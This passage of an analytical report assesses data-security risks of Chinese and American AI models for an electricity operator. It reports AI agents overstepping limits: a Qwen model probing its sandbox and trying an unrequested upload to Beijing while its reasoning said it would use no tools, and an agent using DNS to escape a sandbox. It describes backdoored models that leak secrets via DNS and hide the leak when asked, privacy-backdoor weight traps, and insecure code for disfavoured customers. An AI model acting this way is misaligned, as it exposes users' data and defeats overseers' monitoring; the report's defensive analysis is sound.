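American hosts also keep data that customers might expect them to delete. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers. The order covered most consumer accounts but not business customers on the Enterprise plan. OpenAI objected, and the general duty to preserve new conversations ended that September. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

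### What governments can compel a host to hand over

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with law", but it also requires intelligence agencies to respect people's lawful rights. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations and citizens to cooperate when police or state security agencies collect data for national security or criminal investigations, but the agencies must follow strict approval procedures.

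Lawyers disagree about how much Chinese law limits the government's power to make companies help it spy. In 2018 the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun argued, in an opinion for Huawei, that the law did not let the government force the company to plant backdoors in its equipment. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied that the wording of the statutes mattered less than whether a company could refuse an order in practice, since Chinese courts do not restrain the security agencies. The Chinese government says it does not ask companies to break other countries' laws to collect data abroad.

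The United States can also obtain data held abroad. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a company subject to American jurisdiction must hand over data it controls in response to a valid warrant, wherever it stores the data. For foreign intelligence, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has allowed the government to compel communications providers to help collect the messages of foreigners outside the country. A special court approves the general rules each year but does not issue a warrant for each target. American agencies reported about 292,000 targets for 2024. Congress widened the definition of a provider that year. An AI host would probably qualify, although no published ruling has settled this for chatbots.

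The American system has more outside checks than China's. Companies have challenged orders in court, judges have published some of their rulings, and the government publishes the number of targets. China publishes no comparable figure. But American law protects foreigners abroad much less than it protects Americans, which is one reason the European Union's highest court struck down a data-transfer agreement with the United States in 2020. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate he could not guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities, though he said it had never happened.

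An operator outside both China and the United States could reasonably avoid sending tickets about substation faults to hosts in either country. Alibaba never receives the tickets if the operator downloads a Qwen model, so using the model does not by itself give the Chinese government anything to demand from the company. The tickets are more exposed on the rented machines used for fine-tuning. If an American company owns those machines, the US government could use the CLOUD Act to demand the tickets, even if the machines are in the operator's own country.

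### What encrypted traffic reveals

An outsider may learn something about a conversation without help from the host. Encryption hides the words sent between a customer and a hosted model, but it doesn't hide the size or timing of the messages. Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces as they write it. Each encrypted piece is about as long as the original plus a fixed amount, so the sequence of lengths and delays depends on the answer. An internet provider, a government or someone on the same wireless network could record this sequence.

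In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or tested how much this sequence reveals about a conversation's topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and mixed the answers with answers to more than 11,000 unrelated questions. They trained a program to recognise the topic from the lengths and delays alone. For many of the 28 hosted models they tested, it separated the money-laundering answers from the rest almost perfectly.

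Finding one sensitive conversation among 10,000 others is harder. If a program catches a share *r* of the sensitive conversations and wrongly flags a share *φ* of the rest, the share of its alarms that are correct is

*r* / (*r* + 10,000*φ*).

If the program catches 98 per cent of sensitive conversations (*r*) and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others (*φ*), only about one alarm in 100 is correct. A spy can reduce false alarms by raising the alarm threshold, but the program will then miss most of the sensitive conversations. The researchers estimated that, for many models, a higher threshold would make every alarm correct while still catching between 5 and 20 per cent of the sensitive conversations. They projected this from a test with about as many unrelated questions as the scenario assumes, so a spy monitoring real traffic would probably get some false alarms.

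The method identifies topics chosen in advance but does not recover the text. A spy could use it to learn that someone at the electricity company was asking about failed transformers, but not which substation was affected. OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding text of random length to each piece of an answer, which Microsoft says makes the attack impractical. Other hosts may not have done this. A model on the operator's own server sends no such traffic over the internet.

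### How a downloaded model could send data out

An agent can send data out directly with its tools. A model without tools can sometimes do it through the program that displays its answers. Suppose an engineer asks the model about a ticket, and the operator's chat window automatically loads any picture that an answer links to. A tampered model could put details from the ticket in the picture's web address. The engineer's browser would then send those details to the owner of the address when it requested the picture.

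Operators often try to prevent leaks by running an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with little or no internet access. Many sandboxes block ordinary traffic but still allow lookups through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) shows how a tampered model could use these lookups to leak data.

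The owner of a domain runs a server that answers lookups for names within it. If a program looks up "k7q2.example.com", other servers pass the request along until it reaches the owner's server, which can record "k7q2". A spy who owns a domain can therefore receive a password through a series of lookups, without the victim's machine contacting the spy's server directly.

Researchers at JFrog trained an adapter for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, in about three hours on one Apple computer. In the first exchange of a conversation, the altered model checks whether it has a shell, a tool that runs operating-system commands. If so, it issues one command that reads a secret, such as an access key, from the machine's settings and sends it out through DNS. The model then answers the user normally.

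| Condition | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shell, secret and network available | 25 | Sent the lookups every time, though 5 got no reply in time |
| Lookup program, secret or network missing | 15 | Issued the command, but leaked nothing |
| No shell | 5 | Did nothing unusual |
| Instructions forbidding the behaviour | 20 | Issued the command every time |
| Format for calling tools not seen in training | 9 | Leaked the secret twice |
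| Original Qwen3-8B, without the adapter | 24 | Never tried |

When the researchers asked the altered model what it had run, it did not reveal the leak in any of 10 trials. In a separate test, they blocked all traffic except DNS and reconstructed the secret from the lookup records.

The attack works only if the system runs the model's first command without human approval, the command can read a secret, and lookups can reach the public internet. The operator's current setup does not meet the first condition because an engineer checks each script. A sandbox that allows lookups only of approved names would also stop the leak, and in the researchers' test the refused lookups revealed the attack. The attacker would still have to persuade someone to download the adapter, and the researchers have not reported finding one like it on a hub.

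This backdoor is also easier to catch than one with a secret trigger. Because any shell sets it off, testers can give the model a shell and a fake password and record every lookup. An attacker could avoid that test by adding another condition. Haryati and Zychlinski describe a different project, SilentCall, whose agents behaved correctly until the computer's date reached a chosen year. After that, they sent out credentials in at least 99.6 per cent of the requests meant to trigger the leak.

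A model may find the DNS route without an attacker's help. Haryati and Zychlinski cite a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI research agent discovered during training that DNS lookups still worked in its sandbox and used them to consult an outside chatbot. Nobody had trained it to do so. OpenAI then paused work with tools on its most capable models while it fixed the problem.

### Models built to expose fine-tuning data

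A tampered base model could also help a spy recover the operator's ten years of maintenance tickets from the fine-tuned model. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) showed how to build a trap that stores an individual training example in the model's weights during fine-tuning.

A simple version uses one unit of the network. Let *x* be the list of numbers that represents a ticket inside the model. The unit computes max(0, *w* · *x* + *b*), where *w* is a list of weights and *b* is a single weight. The attacker sets these so that few tickets make the result positive. When one does, a basic training step changes the weights to

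*w*′ = *w* − *ax* and *b*′ = *b* − *a*,

where *a* depends on the size of the step and the model's error. The attacker knows *w* and *b* from the published model. Anyone who also obtains *w*′ and *b*′ can calculate

*x* = (*w* − *w*′) / (*b* − *b*′).

If one number in *x* is 3 and *a* is 0.2, the matching weight falls by 0.6 and *b* falls by 0.2. Dividing 0.6 by 0.2 recovers the 3. The attacker designs the unit to switch off after this step so that later tickets don't overwrite the stored one, and can use many such units to store many tickets.

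Feng and Tramèr built such traps into several types of network, including transformers, which language models use. A spy needs the fine-tuned weights to read the traps directly, and the electricity company keeps those weights on an internal server. The cloud operator could have copied them during fine-tuning, and anyone could get them if the company published its model. This simple trap would fail if the company trained only an adapter, because the base model's weights wouldn't change.

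Later work suggests that a spy may be able to extract a model's training data without having its weights. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes base models that researchers had trained to repeat their training questions when given a special instruction. The models kept this ability after somebody else fine-tuned them. By sending requests to the finished models, the researchers recovered up to 76.3 per cent of 5,000 fine-tuning questions word for word in realistic conditions. If the operator put its model behind a public help page, an attacker who had planted this backdoor could try to extract tickets by chatting with it. An outsider could not do this with an internal model that only a few engineers can reach.

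### A Qwen model's attempted upload to Beijing

In October 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere caught a downloaded model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, trying to send a file to China. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published on 26 October, challenged the common belief that data stays in-house when a company runs a model on its own servers. Alibaba had released the open-weight model in August. It has 125 billion weights and uses 6 billion at a time (Willison, 2026, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*).

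According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), Cohere was testing Qwen3.8 on CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark for agents that do a security analyst's work, and had asked it to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. In its reasoning before acting, the model wrote that it would use no tools. It then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had and read the network settings. Next it tried to upload a short test string to a storage address on Alibaba's cloud in Beijing.

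The sandbox had no internet access, so the upload failed. Cohere says the request would have reached the server from an ordinary developer's laptop. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule. One normal rerun is little evidence about a behaviour this rare, which Cohere saw in fewer than one call in 100,000.

At that maximum rate, a service handling 10 million agent actions a week could have 100 attempts among them, according to Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026). If the operator's future agent took 20,000 actions a week, it would make at most about one attempt every five weeks. These estimates assume that Cohere's tests resemble ordinary work, but they may not, because the tests involved malware and suspicious network traffic.

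Cohere then looked for what had triggered the behaviour. *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Cohere gave the model the start of the model's own network command and had it write the rest hundreds of times. Between 23 and 36 per cent of the completions contained 169.254.169.254, an address from which servers on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft collect temporary access keys. Cohere interpreted this as an attempt to steal credentials. When Cohere added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions with a web address rose from 4 to 92 per cent. The share naming a host on Cohere's watchlist, most often an Alibaba file service, rose from 0.5 to 23 per cent.

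*ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* (Сизов, 2026) reports critics' objection that Cohere had steered the model towards the behaviour. The objection is valid for the completion tests. The chance that a model contacts an Alibaba host is the chance that it starts a network command multiplied by the chance that it then picks such a host. Cohere's tests supplied the start of the command, so they measured only the second chance. If the model started a suitable command by itself once in 50,000 actions and then chose a watchlist host 23 per cent of the time, it would contact one about once in 217,000 actions. The objection does not apply to the original upload attempt, which the model made without such help.

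### A leftover from training or a deliberate backdoor?

Cohere said it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. Most researchers quoted in the coverage thought it was probably a leftover from training. Developers train agents in thousands of simulated tasks and reward them for completing each one. If Alibaba's simulations regularly saved files to Alibaba's cloud, the model could have learned to save files there even when nobody asked it to.

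According to Сизов's account of a TechCrunch interview, Cohere co-founder Ivan Zhang said the company's own models had picked up strange habits in training and sometimes became "very creative" about trying to get out of their sandboxes. Tao of Mac's *When OpenCode decides to use a Chinese proxy* (2026) may describe a similar habit. A programmer's coding agent lost its DNS connection and began to install packages through a Chinese proxy, a server that forwards requests. The lost connection was a reason to look for another route, but nobody had asked Qwen to upload anything.

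A related explanation is that Qwen memorised some of its training data. If Alibaba did not clean its agents' old activity logs before training on them, Qwen might repeat a command or address from those logs. Constantin reports that a developer complained in August about a Qwen3.8 model producing unrequested signed links to Alibaba storage, and that another project recorded eleven fetches from one Alibaba host in September. A signed link contains a code that proves permission to open it. Finding the same valid codes in several users' outputs would be strong evidence of memorisation. Codes that had never worked would suggest that the model had learned only the format of such links.

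The model's behaviour fits a leftover from training better than a working spy tool. It tried to upload a test string instead of anything valuable, then checked whether the upload had worked, as a script in a training exercise might. The security company Check Point found varied destinations when it replayed the behaviour, according to Wes (2026) in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*. A spy would more likely use a few addresses under their control. The address for access keys is also weak evidence of Chinese spying, because it appears widely in public documentation and a request to it stays within the customer's own cloud. A spy would need a further step to get the keys out.

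None of this rules out intent, since an attacker could use a test upload to check whether a route works before stealing data later. But an attacker would gain little from an upload that happens at random and carries no real data. A condition that reliably made the model send real secrets to the same address would be stronger evidence of a backdoor.

*加國 Cohere 揭露：阿里巴巴 AI 模型曾嘗試連線北京伺服器 引發資安疑慮* (林, 2026) reports that Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said he was most troubled that the Alibaba model's reasoning gave no sign it was about to try to connect to a server in Beijing, so monitoring the reasoning would not have prevented the attempt. Written reasoning is not a complete record of how a model chooses its next action. A model can state one plan and then follow a habit from training, so the mismatch may not be deception, even though it looks like it.

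Cohere had a commercial reason to publicise the case, since it competes with Qwen and sells its own models to businesses and governments as a "sovereign" alternative. It published its post less than a week after the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. In the post, Cohere asked governments to clarify whether such restrictions cover Chinese models that run on government computers. Cohere's commercial interest is a reason to check its claims, and the company made that easier by publishing the raw records of its tests with a script for repeating them. Сизов reports that one early sceptic who read the records found convincing evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but no evidence that Alibaba had installed a backdoor or that the model had deliberately hidden its intentions.

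Alibaba was not immediately available for comment when Reuters contacted it outside business hours. The accounts by Constantin and Сизов also include no reply from the company. Alibaba could help settle the question by checking who owned the Beijing storage address and whether its training simulations had used it.

An accidental upload could still leak data. If the operator's agent behaved the same way and uploaded a real ticket instead of a test string, whoever controlled the storage address could read it. If a model often made up the same unclaimed storage name, a criminal who noticed could register that name and wait for uploads, much as attackers can claim abandoned account names on Hugging Face. Nobody has reported such an attack on Qwen's users.

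## Do some models write less secure code depending on who the user is?

Cohere tested what a Qwen model did with its tools, but a model can also do harm through the code it writes. The electricity operator's model writes scripts after reading standing instructions that may well name the company and its country. Three companies have reported that some Chinese models write less secure code when the prompt names a customer or cause that the Chinese government opposes. All three sell services that such findings help promote, so it matters how they reached their conclusions.

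### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. CrowdStrike ran the model on its own machines, so filters on DeepSeek's service could not affect the answers.

The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. They put a standing instruction to generate code before each task, sometimes adding a phrase unrelated to the task, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They used 121 wordings of the instruction and sent every combination of task and wording five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model.

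A second language model, the judge, scored each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person also scored 85 of the answers, and measured against those scores, the judge identified vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy. Random mistakes by the judge would tend to hide a gap between customers. Mistakes could create a gap only if the judge scored code differently because it mentioned, say, Tibet.

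DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time when the prompt had no added phrase, and 27.2 per cent of the time when it included "an industrial control system based in Tibet". This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43 per cent (27.2 / 19 = 1.43), though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50 per cent.

Each wording received only 50 × 5 = 250 requests. If both figures come from 250 answers, a gap this large in either direction would occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time. But CrowdStrike tested other wordings too, and even if 120 phrases made no difference at all, about two would be expected to show an increase this large. CrowdStrike also reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Falun Gong (a religious movement banned in China), Uyghurs and Tibet in general, which would be much stronger evidence, but it did not publish the rates.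 Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that the company had picked out particularly bad results and assumed that the unpublished ones were milder.

In another experiment, the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 to build a website for a Uyghur community, using a prompt with several sensitive phrases. The site worked, but anyone could access its administration page. They repeated the request and found severe flaws every time, while a similar site for football fans had less serious flaws.

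CrowdStrike found similar and often stronger effects in a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on DeepSeek-R1's answers. A company that chose this model because it was built on an American one would still have been exposed to this behaviour. CrowdStrike reports how often the Western models in the study wrote vulnerable code without any added phrase (16 per cent for one, according to Uren), but not whether political phrases changed that rate.

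Adam Meyers, an executive at CrowdStrike, which sells security products, described the finding to Cyber Daily as a supply-chain risk. But the company thought DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained the model specifically to write insecure code.

### Booz Allen's comparison of five models

In May 2026 the American consulting firm Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), describes how each model's vulnerability score changed when the prompt mentioned a US government agency. The example task was to build an internal administration console, where staff manage user accounts and read activity logs. The firm also measured how often the models refused to write code for imaginary US government projects concerning China.

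| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US agency | Refusals of China-related tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | No change | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −18% | 2% |

The chart of code scores doesn't give margins of error or the number of runs behind each result. These omissions matter most for small changes, such as DeepSeek's 5 per cent, which Booz Allen counts among its evidence that three of four Chinese models write worse code for the US government. A few unlucky answers might produce a change of that size. The percentages also don't show the starting level, since a rise from 0.1 to 0.23 and a rise from 1 to 2.3 are both 130 per cent.

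The full experiment had 3,389 runs, using eight tasks, 27 customer descriptions, five longer user descriptions and two languages. Only 1,016 runs, or 30 per cent, received a vulnerability score. Spread evenly over five models and 27 customers, that would be seven or eight scored runs per combination, though Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times, according to its technical appendix.

Booz Allen attributes the unscored runs to refusals. But the five refusal rates in the table average 35 per cent, and those are for tasks chosen to provoke refusals. Unless the runs were very unevenly divided between models, refusals alone can't easily explain why 70 per cent of runs were unscored.

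The refusal results contain a plainer contradiction. Booz Allen paired each task about China with one about Russia. One pair requested a tool to detect Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, on American infrastructure networks, and a similar tool for the Russian group Cozy Bear. According to the appendix, every Chinese model refused the Chinese version and accepted the Russian version "in all cases". That cannot be true, because the published refusal rates for China-related tasks range from 8 per cent, for DeepSeek, to 80 per cent. The rates do support the weaker claim that every Chinese model refused some of these tasks and most refused far more often than Claude. The firm published no rates for the Russian versions, so readers cannot check how selective the refusals were.

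The security of Claude's code also depended on the customer. If its score was 18 per cent lower for a US agency than for an unnamed user, then the unnamed user's score was 22 per cent higher than the agency's (1 / 0.82 = 1.22). An ordinary company would want the better code too, even if a developer might welcome extra care for a government system. The list of customers included a Chinese government agency, which would have tested whether Claude writes less secure code for a Chinese customer, but the published charts do not cover it. They also omit the wording closest to the electricity operator's case, "a US critical-infrastructure operator (power grid)".

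Booz Allen recommends banning Chinese models from US government and critical infrastructure work, although it admits that it has no proof of intent, found no backdoors in the code and ran only one experiment. The firm sells AI evaluation and government technology services, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. The article also reports that Kimi had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models, below Claude's, so the results do not support a simple ranking by country.

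### Hirundo's working attacks on Qwen3-Coder

Hirundo's experiment, which Luria described in October 2026, was narrower but measured flaws better. The company asked a version of Qwen3-Coder with 30 billion weights to write the same small web application, where each user creates an account and saves a secret that nobody else should be able to read. Only the phrase naming the customer changed between prompts. The model built 190 apps each for a US defence contractor, a Chinese defence contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group, and 380 for neutral prompts, which named either no customer or a football fan club.

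Hirundo then ran the apps and attacked them with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark. It counted an app as hackable if at least one attack succeeded, so the results don't depend on another model's opinion of the code. But many of the apps were not finished products, because Hirundo did not require them to pass the benchmark's full functional check, which most would have failed.

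anoni.net's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) and Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, both give the main result as 70 per cent hackable for the US contractor against 59 per cent for the Chinese one. Hirundo's headline figure is that the American app was "19% more likely" to be hackable. Both descriptions are correct. The difference is 70 − 59 = 11 percentage points, and the ratio is 70 / 59 = 1.19. In practice, out of every 100 apps, the American customer gets 11 more hackable ones than the Chinese customer does.

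Hirundo also reported that nearly half of the Hong Kong group's apps let any logged-in user read everyone's secrets, against about a third of the neutral ones, which it calculates as a 28 per cent increase. When the prompt also contained security instructions, 74 per cent of the US contractor's 70 apps were hackable, against 59 per cent of the 140 apps for neutral customers.

Even the best of these rates is poor. Uren remarks that anyone using the code would need other safeguards, whoever the customer was. American models have a similar weakness. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a test of four American models on 200 tasks. Checkmarx, a security company, paid for the test. The models solved 83 to 95 per cent of the tasks, but only 24 to 36 per cent of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was designed to provoke. The tasks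 differ from Hirundo's, so the two sets of results cannot be used to rank the models against each other.

### Could the 11-point gap be luck?

A two-proportion test compares the gap with the variation we would expect if the customer's name made no difference. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> be the two rates, *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> the numbers of apps, and *p* the rate for all the apps together. Then

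*z* = (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*n*<sub>2</sub>)].

Seventy per cent of 190 is 133 apps and 59 per cent is about 112, for a total of 245 out of 380, so *p* is 0.645. The gap is 0.111, the square root is 0.049 and *z* is 2.25. If the name made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 2.4 per cent of the time. Researchers commonly call a result significant if this probability, the p-value, is below 5 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1.5 to 20 points, so the true effect could be trivial or nearly twice the reported size.

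Making three comparisons raises the chance that at least one will look significant by luck. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. For the gap between the two contractors, 0.024 × 3 = 0.07, which is no longer significant. The gap with security instructions, with a p-value of about 0.025, also loses significance. For the Hong Kong leaks, the rounded figures suggest a p-value slightly below 0.02, so that result is borderline. The Bonferroni correction is strict, though. A common alternative, which limits the expected share of false findings, would keep all three results because each p-value is below 0.05.

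Three may also be too few comparisons to correct for. Hirundo's headline claims compare a US contractor with a Chinese one, a Hong Kong group with neutral customers, and a US contractor with neutral customers. But four types of customer make six possible pairs, and two kinds of flaw make 12 possible comparisons, even without counting the security instructions. If Hirundo chose its headlines after seeing the results, the corrected value for the two contractors would be 0.024 × 12 ≈ 0.29.

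According to anoni.net, Hirundo used the task with the clearest gap in a small sample of 11. This choice doesn't invalidate the test for that task if all the apps in the main experiment were new, but the average gap across ordinary programming work is probably smaller.

### Sabotage or a side effect of censorship?

A developer could train a model to write weaker code for certain customers, as researchers have done with experimental backdoors. But those backdoors usually work almost every time, while the effect here is weak. If Alibaba had wanted to attack American contractors, it would have gained 11 hackable apps per 100 on top of the 59 it could have expected anyway. Anyone with standard attack tools could also exploit those apps, and Chinese customers would get insecure code too. This makes sabotage a poor first guess but doesn't rule it out, since a saboteur might accept a weak effect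 because it is easy to deny.

CrowdStrike's preferred explanation is that censorship training also affected how the model writes code. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a developer may train its model to treat some groups as objectionable. Other researchers have found that training a model to behave badly in one narrow area can make it behave badly elsewhere, an effect called emergent misalignment. The model might have learned a negative association with the word "Uyghurs" that makes its code worse, without anyone intending it.

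The evidence for the censorship itself is good. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases. Sometimes it wrote a detailed plan in its reasoning and then declined in a single sentence. CrowdStrike's tests used no outside filter, so the refusals came from the model's weights. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* describes another study of locally run DeepSeek-R1 that reached the same conclusion.

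The evidence that censorship makes code worse is weaker. In one of Booz Allen's examples, a rule against helping with military systems appeared in MiniMax's reasoning, but the model still wrote the requested code, which relied on six packages that didn't exist. A single example can't show that the rule caused the errors. The firm's figures for the five models loosely fit the explanation. Ranking the models by refusal rate gives the same order as ranking them by change in code, except that two neighbouring pairs are swapped. But 8 of the 120 possible orders would match at least this well, so a random order would do so about 7 per cent of the time.

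Spillover also explains the results for some customers better than for others. It would be unsurprising for a Hong Kong democracy group, but Chinese content rules do not forbid discussing American federal agencies. A rule against military work could affect defence contractors, but it should affect the Chinese and American contractors equally.

### Unusual prompts and missing answers

The added phrases may simply disturb the model. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that tiny changes to a prompt can lead several models, including Qwen3-Coder and Meta's CodeLlama, to write less secure code. *The Language of Security* (2026) tested open models by removing one phrase at a time from programming requests, and treats phrasing as a way for developers to control security.

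American models are also sensitive to non-political wording. *Usability as a Weapon* (2026) tested prompts with added requirements that put pressure on security, for example by presenting it as an obstacle to flexibility. The most effective type of pressure succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.2-chat 98.1 per cent of the time. These prompts applied much more pressure than a customer's name does, so they don't directly explain Hirundo's result, but they show that a large change in code security can have a non-political cause.

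Hirundo's comparison of two contractors is fairly well controlled, because "a US defense contractor" is no stranger a phrase than "a Chinese defense contractor". Even so, any change of wording might shift the hackable rate slightly for no political reason, and the two-proportion test does not account for this. Suppose each customer name shifts the rate at random by a typical 5 points. The two names then add a variance of 2 × 5<sup>2</sup> = 50 to the 24 from sampling chance. The typical random gap becomes √74, or 8.6 points, and the p-value for an 11-point gap rises from 0.024 to about 0.2. Nobody has measured the size of this shift for Hirundo's task. A researcher could measure it by naming contractors from ten or twenty countries, and could then check whether the American one stands out.

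Refusals can produce a gap between users even if the model writes the same code for everyone whenever it answers. Suppose a researcher sends 100 requests, 60 for easy tasks where 10 per cent of the answers are vulnerable and 40 for hard tasks where 40 per cent are. A model that answers them all writes 6 + 16 = 22 vulnerable programs, or 22 per cent. If it refuses 40 of the easy requests for one customer, it writes 2 + 16 = 18 vulnerable programs out of 60, or 30 per cent. The rate is 8 points higher only because the model refused requests that it usually answers safely.

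This could badly affect Booz Allen's results, since 70 per cent of its runs have no score, and it could also affect CrowdStrike's figures for Falun Gong. CrowdStrike published no refusal rate for Tibet, so the size of the problem there is unknown. Comparing only tasks that the model answered for both customers, and reporting refusals separately, would fix this. Hirundo's gap cannot come from a changing mix of easy and hard tasks, because every app performed the same task.

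### What Hirundo's retrained model proves

Hirundo used further training to remove Qwen3-Coder's political alignment, a method called unlearning. On the company's own set of 500 questions, the share of answers it judged censored, biased or propagandistic fell from 46.6 to 4.0 per cent. When Hirundo repeated the app experiment, none of the three gaps was statistically significant. Luria says this proves that the weakness is in the weights and that removing the alignment removes it.

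The difference between customers almost certainly came from the model itself. Hirundo ran both versions itself with the same prompts and settings, so no filter at Alibaba could have caused it. The retraining adds evidence that changing the weights can reduce the gaps.

The unlearning result is weaker evidence that political alignment caused the gaps. Unlearning changes many weights at once, and other training might have had the same effect. Hirundo could test this by training a second copy of the model for the same amount on unrelated material. If the gaps also disappeared in that copy, political alignment would be a less likely cause.

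A gap may still exist after retraining even if it is no longer statistically significant. Suppose the gap between the two contractors fell from 11 points to 5. With 190 apps per customer, a 5-point gap would not be significant. But each gap has a standard error (the typical size of its random variation) of about 5 points, so the 6-point drop has a standard error of about 7 points and could easily be luck. To test whether retraining narrowed the gap, the gaps before and after it should be compared directly.

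In a further comparison, Hirundo found that the retrained model still wrote significantly worse apps for the US contractor than for neutral customers. Hirundo interprets this as the effect moving from the customer's country to its type of organisation. That would fit an ordinary wording effect that the retraining did not change. On ten other programming tasks, the retrained model's apps were hackable about as often as the original's, so a company that switched to it would still have to check the code. Hirundo acknowledges that its study cannot show whether anyone introduced the weakness on purpose.

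### Has anyone repeated the results?

anoni.net looked for an independent replication of Hirundo's study and had found none by 1 November 2026, nor any response from the Qwen team. The closest thing is the agreement between Booz Allen and Hirundo, which both found that Qwen3-Coder wrote worse code for an American government or defence customer. They used different tasks and ways of scoring, which makes a shared measurement error less likely. But they did not work independently of earlier studies. Booz Allen's short prompts closely follow CrowdStrike's, and Hirundo took its football fan club from Booz Allen. All three also had a commercial reason to publish a striking result.

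Later evidence on DeepSeek is weaker. Booz Allen found only a 5 per cent change, but it tested a newer model than CrowdStrike did, V4-Pro, and requested code for a US agency rather than a customer in Tibet. Its result therefore neither confirms nor refutes CrowdStrike's finding.

A replication of Hirundo's experiment would need to be larger than the original. If the true gap is 11 points, a test with 190 apps per customer has only about a 60 per cent chance of finding a significant difference, so not finding one would be only weak evidence that there is no gap. About 290 apps per customer would raise the chance to 80 per cent. Researchers should also choose the tasks and comparisons in advance, use several wordings for each customer, and run American models on the same prompts, including ones that name Chinese agencies.

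The electricity operator could run a smaller test of its own by having the model write the same substation scripts with the company's real name in its standing instructions, then an invented name, then no name. If the real name makes the scripts less secure, the engineers can leave it out. The model might still infer the customer from place names in the tickets, so they would need to test altered tickets too.

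## How can a shared model influence what its users believe and decide?

A model's advice is harder to test than its code. Hirundo could attack the apps its model wrote and count how many leaked their secrets. But if the electricity operator asks its model which of two transformers to buy, a slanted answer can read as well as an honest one.

### From open refusals to quiet recommendations

Refusals are the easiest form of influence to notice, because the user asks for something and doesn't get it. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu report that DeepSeek refused their request for travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

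A slanted answer gives information but favours one side. CEPA, an American policy institute, describes an Estonian report on DeepSeek's answers about the war in Ukraine. When asked about Russian atrocities in the town of Bucha, DeepSeek vaguely acknowledged international concern and added, unprompted, that China "has consistently supported peace and dialogue". A reader who knows the subject would probably notice the slant.

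Omissions are harder to spot because a reader could confirm every sentence of an answer and still not learn what was missing. When Pan and Xu asked about internet censorship in China, one Chinese model replied that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law. It did not mention the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites.

A model can make biased recommendations whenever it chooses between job applicants, suppliers or explanations of the same evidence. Most choices have sensible reasons on both sides, so the model can justify either. Suppose two manufacturers' electrical transformers are equally good, but the buyer's model recommends one of them 60 per cent of the time instead of 50. The buyer's engineers would need about 200 recommendations for an 80 per cent chance of detecting this bias at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A company that buys two transformers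 a year would take a century to collect that many. A tester could collect them in an afternoon, but would first have to think of comparing those two manufacturers. The weaker code that some models write for certain customers is hard to notice for the same reason.

### Training data and propaganda

Training text can slant a model's answers even if its developer doesn't intend it. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, shared long passages with those articles. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded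 those sites would still collect most of the matching documents.

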